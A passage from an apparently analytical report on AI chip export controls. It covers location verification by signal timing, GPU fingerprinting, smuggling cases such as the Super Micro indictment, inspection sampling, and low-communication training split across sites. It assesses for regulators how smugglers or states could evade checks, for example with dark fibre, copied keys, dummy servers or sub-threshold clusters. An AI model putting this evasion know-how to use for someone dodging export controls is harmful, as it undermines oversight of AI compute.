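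The firmware licence is easier to repair, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware and the manufacturer can replace it in an update. However, the chip has to check the manufacturer's signature on that update, and the circuits that do this may be impossible to change. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware needs replacing when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. An attacker who can forge the manufacturer's signature doesn't need to forge licences, since they can install firmware that doesn't check for a licence.

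A different defence for embedded off-switches is to use several signature schemes across the blocks on one chip. Forged ECDSA licences would not unlock the blocks that use other schemes, and the chip needs all its blocks. Some blocks could use secret keys shared with the authority. These keys don't rely on public-key mathematics, but they could leak, so Ansari's concern about side channels applies to them in full.

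Other blocks could avoid cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, and a valid monthly licence would reveal the 50 bits that the nonce selects. The paper allows for 100 licences over five years, which would expose half the bits, and estimates that guessing the missing part of a licence would then take about a year at one guess per second. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because an owner can keep restarting the chip until the nonce selects mostly bits that earlier licences have revealed, which would cut the guessing time to weeks or less. After a mathematical breakthrough, these blocks would still give the authority time to recall the chips or send inspectors to the sites it knows about.

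## Checking where exported chips are

An authority that issues expiring licences for chips has to decide which ones to renew, and a front company will always report that its chips are where they should be. Location verification can check such reports remotely. The most promising method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no network can carry a signal faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

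### From a delay to a distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a scheme built on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark measures the round-trip time, RTT. If the chip is at distance *d* and signals travel at speed *v*, the trip there and back takes at least 2*d*/*v*. The chip also needs some processing time *t* to sign. Cables rarely run straight and routers cause delays, so RTT is at least 2*d*/*v* + *t*. Rearranging gives an upper limit on the distance:

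*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t*)/2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds after subtracting the processing time, the chip is within 1,000 km. But an attacker who relays the signals by radio or laser for most of the way can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, and the chip could then be about 1,500 km away. If the regulator also subtracts one millisecond more than the attacker needs for processing, the chip can be a further 100 km away if the signals travel through fibre, or 150 km at the vacuum speed. The safest choice is to subtract only the shortest processing time any attacker could achieve.

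In IAPS's example, a Japanese company buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real network measurements give a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed signals travel in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the chip could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. That range includes China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

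At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo grows to 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to answer, including its processing time, to rule out various places.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Longest round trip, fibre speed | Longest round trip, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
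| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai, China | 1,370 km | 13.7 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |

Location is easy to check in Singapore, since a chip in the same city as the landmark can respond in time over an ordinary connection. Even a chip that really is in Gdansk would probably need a direct cable to the landmark to respond in time.

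### What a slow reply means

An attacker can delay a reply but can't make it faster than the physical limit. The reply time therefore gives only a maximum distance to the chip, and a slower reply rules out fewer places. Even a quick reply doesn't prove that the chip is in a particular building, because the chip could be anywhere within that distance. Using several landmarks can narrow the area to places within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the result an "alibi" because it can disprove a claimed location outside that area but can't confirm one inside it.

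An alibi also depends on knowing where the landmarks are. In that paper's test, one of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible response time because its operator had registered the wrong location. The software can discard one such outlier, but an attacker who controls many landmarks could produce consistent false results. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved a computer's apparent location by about 700 km.

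Internet routing can delay a chip's reply enough to make the chip seem farther away than it is. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. After some experiments, IAPS expected that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail chips that were where their owners said they were, perhaps in more than half of cases.

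Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 50 of them. If half of the other chips fail the location test, investigators have about 5,000 chips to look into, of which 1% were diverted. If better-placed landmarks cut that failure rate to 1%, investigators have about 150 chips to look into, and a third of them were diverted. False alarms will mostly affect whole buildings at once, so one good connection at a large data centre could clear thousands of chips.

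A regulator could reduce false alarms by allowing for typical network delays in the location test, but an attacker could then make a distant chip pass by using dark fibre, which is spare cable that a customer can lease for its own traffic. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even the higher figure comes to $1.4 million a year, which is less than 5% of the price of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each. Dark fibre wouldn't work if the test's limit were set at the speed of light in fibre. The attacker would then need radio or lasers, and those would fail too if the limit were set at the speed of light in a vacuum.

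### The key has to stay in the chip

Timing shows how far away the private key is, which helps locate the chip only if nobody has copied the key. If an attacker has a copy, a cheap computer in Tokyo can answer the Osaka landmark while the chip works in Shanghai. Without a copy, the computer would have to forward each message to the chip, and the extra delay would show that the chip is farther away than Tokyo.

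A location check should rely on the GPU's own key, which TEE.fail did not extract. Borrowing a genuine attestation from a GPU elsewhere, as TEE.fail did, wouldn't defeat the check, because the landmark times whichever GPU signs the reply.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that a laboratory might extract that key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. But a smuggler has a harder task than someone who only wants to forge reports. The stolen key is useful for hiding the chip it came from, so the smuggler gains little by destroying the chip to get it. The smuggler also has to repeat the work for every chip, unless somebody finds a class break or leaks the manufacturer's copies of the keys.

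### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes the GPU's many processors race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs between chips and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

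Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and record the fingerprint each one produced. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the recorded one. The owner couldn't reuse an old fingerprint because each check would use a different seed.

The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

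These are good results for a first test, but the researchers only tried to tell 24 cooperative chips apart. A landmark has to check whether a reply came from one particular chip or from something built to imitate it, and the researchers didn't test any imitations. They also say they need to try more chips and seeds, and to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes.

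Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance at the speed signals travel in fibre. To keep the error below 100 km, the regulator would have to predict the fastest possible run time to within a millisecond. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could gain time by optimising the program or overclocking the chip (running it faster than its rated speed). Using a quick signed reply for location and a separate fingerprint for identity wouldn't help, because a decoy with a copied key could send the reply while the distant chip produced the fingerprint.

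Registering the chips looks more manageable. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds, and at eight runs per seed the manufacturer would spend about 1.7 hours on each chip. The manufacturer would then have to keep the seeds secret, since an owner who knew them could record all the answers before moving the chip.

### How the methods compare

Other ways of locating a chip are easier to fool. According to IAPS, researchers spent about $200 building a device that fakes GPS signals, and GPS may not work inside a data centre. Another researcher spent less than $120 to fool a system that determines location from nearby networks. IAPS thinks these ways of locating chips may still be enough for companies that are very worried about being caught.

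In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a wider comparison, *Tracking AI Chips*. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explains it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, network-based methods and ping-based location verification, which is CSET's term for timing replies. A method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

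The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two methods would detect for their cost. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one favorable set of assumptions, but weaker evidence about smugglers, because running more scenarios can't show how often a real smuggling ring would copy a key or keep its chips offline. Feldgoise says that ping-based verification has serious limitations, that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter, and that physical inspections remain useful for following up suspicious results.

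*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a few dozen landmarks would suffice and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. The difference hardly matters for feasibility. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But these cost estimates don't include the investigators who would have to visit suspicious sites.

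Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, though they think it could be evaded. A chip can't respond while it is in a crate, so the method misses diversion during shipping and storage. A regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first response, but data centres often open late, so a smuggler can claim for some time that the chips are waiting in a warehouse.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

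In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman notes that Commerce could choose from about four options and would need only one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, lists company attestations alongside audits and location signals. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the Senate bill would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

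The bill doesn't require a chip to stop working if it fails the check. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The clause addresses one of Nvidia's public objections, but it also means that a smuggled chip can keep working without responding to the landmarks. The check then helps only if somebody investigates the missing responses.

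In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, the Chip Security Act was among three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill. On 3 December, when the act was not yet law, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico).

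### Which attacker each side has in mind

Representative Foster has long argued that the technology exists. In May 2025 he told Reuters that much of what tracking requires was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He also says Nvidia told him privately, "of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review article, says this goes further than anything the company has said in public. Foster wants to stop smuggling to China, so he has a hostile owner in mind. But the remark he recalls is about whether Nvidia could build the feature and doesn't establish whether a smuggler could defeat it.

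The best examples of chip tracking involve willing owners. Alphabet reportedly uses similar tracking to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet runs the data centres and wants the system to work, so its success is little evidence that tracking would work on a shell company in Malaysia that is trying to hide its chips.

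Nvidia also designed its software for willing customers. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that the location feature uses communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. This fits the company's public position at the time. Its chief executive spent years insisting that there was no evidence of smuggling, as Grunewald (2026) recalls in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud firms to use the software, so some users may have a reason to cheat.

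The Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that location checks are "potentially infeasible" is most reasonable if the attacker is a smuggling ring, because nobody has published a test of the checks against one. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful prototype on the H100, but they call it rudimentary.

The bill requires only a way to detect that somebody has moved a GPU to China, which a landmark could do. Some opponents are discussing a different goal. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale", partly because an intermediary with ties to China could be using a GPU in Singapore.

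### Verdicts for a reseller, a smuggling ring and a state

Location checks work best against a reseller with a registered business. If it ships chips to Shanghai and the buyer connects them without precautions, the chips will reply too slowly to be in Singapore or Tokyo. If the buyer keeps them offline, the regulator can still trace the missing replies to the reseller, which could lose its customers and its supply of new chips. Detection is therefore likely for a few million dollars a year, provided the regulator has a register of chips, sets strict limits and investigates missing replies. The checks also catch a careless owner who moves servers to another country and leaves the software running.

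A smuggling ring is harder to catch because it can buy through a shell company and close it before anyone visits. The ring could fake the chips' locations by extracting their keys, which would cost $20 million for 1,000 chips at the illustrative $20,000 per chip used earlier, but it can keep the chips offline for free. Location checks can show investigators which suppliers keep selling to companies that vanish, but the investigators probably won't recover the chips. The checks would hinder the ring more if each chip also needed a licence that expired, and the authority renewed it only after the chip replied quickly to a check. Chips kept offline would then stop working, so the ring would have to copy their keys, bypass the licence or keep the chips near the approved site.

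A state that has smuggled chips can ignore the landmarks. If it wants to fake the chips' locations instead, it has more options than a smuggling ring. It can try to extract keys without damaging the chips, look for a firmware flaw it can exploit on all of them, or take over landmarks on its own territory. A fast reply to a landmark outside the state's control is still useful evidence of a single chip's location, because no signal can travel faster than light. For thousands of chips, that evidence depends on their keys staying secret, and a verifier may not find out if the state has obtained them.

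## Smuggling and the deception of inspectors

The smugglers whom prosecutors and journalists have described buy chips through people and companies that are legally allowed to own them, then ship the chips to China with false papers. They don't open chips or copy keys. Smuggling this way is easier because a chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors and a large, scattered network of small resellers. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They mustn't deliberately avoid finding out, but a good front company leaves little evidence of that intent.

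### Front companies, straw buyers and insiders

Some smugglers buy the chips inside the United States. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese firms operating there can buy advanced chips freely, so prosecutors have to wait for an export violation. In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of running a front company in Florida that received $4 million from Chinese firms to buy and export Nvidia chips. A month later, they unsealed charges in a separate case involving $160 million worth of chips. According to the Department of Justice, ALX Solutions, a Californian company at the centre of a third case, was founded shortly after the licence requirement began.

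Other rings work through Southeast Asia. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2026) mentions raids on more than 20 locations in Singapore, where authorities charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips officially bound for Malaysia. The letter also mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible export violations. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that any GPUs went to China.

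On the Common Criteria scale these schemes have no score at all, because nobody attacks the product.

### How many chips reached China

Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 matches the central estimate of 466,000 from Epoch AI, a research group, whose 90% confidence interval runs from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many were newer and faster models, so their total computing power equals that of about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

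Epoch reached this total in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions, which add up to about 157,000 chips. Epoch discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may not have arrived, then scales up for undetected smuggling. The second starts with the black market in China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100 equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

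The detection rate matters most in the first method. If investigators know of 100,000 chips that reached China, a 10% detection rate implies a total of 1 million, while an 80% rate implies 125,000. Epoch uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, although a note gives the upper end as 60%. Epoch bases the median partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the allegations.

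The second method draws on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at CNAS. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's model gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch's 169,000. This agreement only modestly supports either figure, because Epoch reused some of the CNAS assumptions. The conclusion that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips is safer than any particular number.

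### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by the American company Super Micro to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment and states that its contents are allegations.

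According to prosecutors, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, a price derived from Epoch's figures, this would be roughly 16,000 chips, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Annual inspections can't prevent a diversion that takes only a few weeks.

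As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space.

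The defendants allegedly filled warehouses for the audits with thousands of dummy servers that looked like Super Micro's products but didn't work. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add, citing the indictment, that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

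In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers were already copying serial numbers from Super Micro servers onto other machines before inspections.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and the case against them remains unproven. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro is not a defendant, and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

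### Sampling when some of the servers are dummies

Inspectors rarely have time to check every chip, so they check a random sample. If a share *f* of a large stock is missing and they look for *n* chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 5% of the chips missing and a sample of 60, the chance is 95%. But this assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip, as they would if they found an empty slot. Suppose that each missing chip has a stand-in, and that a check exposes a stand-in with probability *e*. The chance of detection is then

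1 − (1 − *fe*)ⁿ

If checking a stand-in exposes it one time in five, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 45%. Inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to bring it back to 95%.

Even this estimate may be optimistic, because it treats each check as an independent chance to spot a fake. The dummies may all look alike, so an inspector who is fooled by one will probably be fooled by the rest. If one inspector in five can recognise them and the others can't, the chance of detection with a sample of 60 chips is only 19%, and a larger sample can't raise it above 20%.

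Inspecting a larger sample would add little in a case like Super Micro, where most of the stock is allegedly missing. If 90% of the chips are missing and each check has a one-in-five chance of detecting a stand-in, ten independent checks have an 86% chance of finding at least one. But if the inspectors only read labels and the labels are perfect copies, they could check every server and find nothing.

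Better checks therefore help more than bigger samples. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works, examining stickers for tampering and verifying the identity of the people present. They also suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then authenticating powered-on chips with their built-in keys. A dummy would fail this test, and the smuggler would have to attack a real chip to copy its key. The smuggler could keep a few real servers for demonstrations, so the inspectors have to be the ones who choose which servers to switch on.

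### Which attacker each check can stop

The table combines Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings with a rough verdict for each attacker.

| Check | Their rating | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Finds gaps and inconsistencies | Forged papers can pass | Can supply forged or official papers |
| Customer checks before sale | Medium | Stops sales to an obviously forbidden buyer | Stops crude shell companies, but not a convincing local firm | Can fund a buyer with a clean history |
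| On-site inspection | High | Finds chips that have moved | Strong if unannounced and inspectors switch servers on | Can refuse entry on its own territory |
| Video inspection | Medium | Finds chips that have moved | Weak against dummies unless it includes live tests | Can also invest in faking the video |
| Random return requests | High | Finds chips that the owner can't produce | Strong if many chips are gone and staff test those returned | Can ignore requests, or help get chips back in time |

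Avellar and Grunewald think document checks on their own work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. Customer checks can reveal hidden owners before a sale but can't show what the buyer does afterwards. Neither kind of check is reliable if the seller's own staff are helping the smuggler. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people accused of helping to forge documents for illegal server exports, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). An outside auditor might catch what an insider hides, but the alleged "friendly" auditor is a good reason for the regulator, rather than the seller or buyer, to choose the auditor.

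Much of the worry about video inspections is that a company will use AI to fake the feed. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or walk to a particular rack. But real footage of a warehouse full of dummy servers would pass those tests, so inspectors should also choose a server and ask staff to start it.

A random return request identifies a chip by its serial number and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. CSET disagrees with the "high" rating because it found that mail-in inspections were not secure enough. The owner might send a replica, or a different chip marked with the right serial number. Embassy staff could catch both by testing the chip's built-in key. A smuggler might also fly the real chip back from China in time, which is manageable for three chips but much harder for 60 running in a Chinese data centre.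 Return requests are therefore better at exposing large-scale smuggling than small-scale smuggling.

The requests also burden owners slightly more than Avellar and Grunewald suggest. Avellar and Grunewald expect them to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace, citing a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a single sample of 60 would more than double the number. The burden on an honest owner is still small, particularly if the regulator lends replacements.

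### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid all of these checks by renting chips in another country, because the chips stay at their declared location. Epoch's totals exclude such rentals. In April 2026, Epoch described them as generally permitted, with limits on certain users and uses. The November 2026 licence rule covers large rentals only if the exporter knows about them, and a Chinese company may be able to hide its involvement by renting through a front company.

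To check rentals, inspectors examine who a cloud company's customers are and how much computing each one receives. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit and rate it "medium". A careless cloud company would probably fail such an audit, but one willing to deceive inspectors to keep a large customer could hide it by splitting its account among several names. Even an honest cloud company may not know what a customer is computing, because confidential computing can hide the work.

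The US government has more leverage over rented chips than smuggled ones. It can press the cloud company to close the account, whereas a smuggled chip without an expiring licence keeps working. But closing the account doesn't undo a training run that has finished.

### Raising the smuggler's costs

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a measure smugglers can evade can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This is true only if the extra cost is large compared with the smuggler's profit. Epoch lists one broker whose 4,800 chips would have cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, a margin of about $10,400 per chip. Another broker's roughly 2,000 chips would have cost $50 million and sold for $103 million, a margin of about $26,500 per chip.

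If a $1,000 dummy server stands in for a server with eight chips, it adds $125 per chip to the smuggler's costs, about 1% of the first broker's margin. An inspection that dummies can pass therefore raises those costs too little to matter. A measure that added $15,000 per chip would eliminate the first broker's margin and leave the second with $11,500. Either broker might charge more, and the number of chips smuggled would then depend on how much Chinese buyers were willing to pay.

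A state can pay the extra cost itself. At $15,000 per chip, covering the 280,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in 2025 would cost $4.2 billion, which a government that sees AI as essential to its security might consider worthwhile. If the state also promises to cover any fines, the main deterrents left for smugglers are prison and the loss of future business.

The known diversion cases don't establish that Beijing supports chip smuggling. Epoch found that they all went through middlemen, and the brokers' margins suggest that smuggling can be profitable without a subsidy. However, selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, which already removes some of the risk. Senator Cotton's letter describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, which is a reason to investigate state support but not proof of it.

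Arrests and supply cut-offs are harder for a state to offset. It can reimburse a fine, but it can't serve a prison sentence for a broker arrested in California, and the export-control charge against Sun carries up to 20 years. If suppliers stop selling to a front company, the state can set up another, but a new firm that suddenly orders billions of dollars of servers should attract attention. Against a state-backed ring, inspections are therefore most useful when they identify the people and suppliers involved quickly enough to stop the next shipment.

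## Training spread over many sites

An authority that loses track of some chips may still be able to find the building where thousands of them end up. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange data several times a second, so developers put them in one cluster with very fast links, and a large cluster is hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Since 2023, however, researchers have developed low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates so rarely that slow links between sites suffice. A developer could use it to spread a large run across many buildings that wouldn't stand out.

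### Rules that look for clusters

Some rules apply to clusters and others to whole training runs. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Machines counted as one cluster only if the links between them exceeded a minimum speed, which Ansari gives as 100 Gbit/s and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives as 300 Gbit/s. The strictest proposal Rahman discusses, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

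A developer who keeps every site below such a limit doesn't have to register any of them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶ still apply to a split run, because they count operations across the whole run, but splitting removes much of the evidence of a large run. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they use, so a regulator who sees no large cluster has little reason to doubt a company that reports nothing.

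A careless owner could fall outside a cluster rule by accident. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres, and expect power shortages to make this more common. A company that splits a training run to get enough electricity may not think to add up the total across sites.

### Local steps and a rare exchange

In the usual way of sharing a run between sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites average their gradients, which are lists of small corrections with one number for each of the model's parameters. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a less talkative method, DiLoCo, in 2023. One round works like this:

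1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Site *r* trains its copy for *H* local steps without contacting the others, and ends with weights *θᵣ*.
3. It computes the difference Δ*ᵣ* = *θ* − *θᵣ*, compresses it and sends it to the other sites.
4. The sites average these differences and make an outer update, *θ*(new) = *θ* − *α* × (average of the Δ*ᵣ*), where *α* sets the size of the update.
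5. Every site loads the new weights and starts the next round.

If *α* is 1 and nothing is lost in compression, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models.

Sites can compress the differences by using fewer bits for each number or by sending only the largest numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that combines both methods, used for a 72-billion-parameter model. Each site sends the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, at two bits each plus a label for their position. The site records what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's difference, so small corrections arrive late instead of disappearing.

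The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that little was wasted in the DiLoCo experiments with up to 500 local steps. Adding sites wastes more. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and if that trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a centralised one.

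### The bandwidth for 100 billion parameters

A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 GB. If a site sends and receives that much at every step, it moves 400 GB. With a step every 10 seconds, the link has to carry

400 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 s = 320 Gbit/s

Now suppose the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, and use four bits per parameter. Each site sends 50 GB and receives 50 GB, so the link has to carry

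100 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 5,000 s = 0.16 Gbit/s, or 160 Mbit/s

That is 2,000 times less, because the chips exchange data 500 times less often and compression shrinks the data by a factor of four. This assumes that the chips keep training during the exchange, which a later version called Streaming DiLoCo allows. Rahman cites average American internet speeds of 310 Mbit/s down and 57 up, so uploading at 80 Mbit/s would need a slightly faster connection than average, which anyone who can afford a room full of AI chips can also afford.

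### Would a "Fixed Set" stop it?

One response is to limit the connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that encrypted links could restrict how many chips an owner can join together. Under a related idea, "Fixed Set", chips can communicate at high speed only within a pod, a group that an authority has approved in advance. Rahman thinks this would directly block the traffic that DiLoCo needs, but whether it would depends on how low the cap on traffic outside the pod is and how many chips share that traffic.

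Suppose a pod has 256 chips, and each chip may exchange at most 1 GB per second with anything outside the pod. The table applies this cap to the 100-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Traffic for the whole pod | Traffic per chip | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange at every step | 40 GB/s | 0.16 GB/s | 16% |
| 500 local steps, four-bit updates | 20 MB/s | 0.08 MB/s | 0.008% |

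The cap wouldn't limit training in either case. With low-communication training, a single chip could carry the whole pod's traffic using 2% of its allowance. Even a full exchange at every step would stay within the cap if the pod had at least 40 chips.

Blocking the rarer exchanges would require a cap below about 80 kilobytes per second per chip. At that speed, an honest owner would need almost three hours to load the model's 200 GB of weights into the pod. An evader could respond by compressing the data more or running more local steps between exchanges.

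Limiting evaders to smaller pods would hinder them more than limiting them to slower links, because each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra data that training requires. In Rahman's simulations, 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of memory in total can train a model of about 91 billion parameters. Fifty older A100s have roughly the same computing power but 4,000 GB of memory, so they can train a much larger model and still count as a small cluster under the draft treaty. Rahman therefore proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of this memory, and estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵-operation run by about half. The evader could still divide the model between sites, but that requires more traffic and reduces the model's quality further.

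### The largest runs so far

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates the sites and "decentralised" when a community contributes them without a central coordinator. The best-known training runs over the internet fall between the two, because a company usually writes the software and chooses the model.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Sites and chips | Efficiency |
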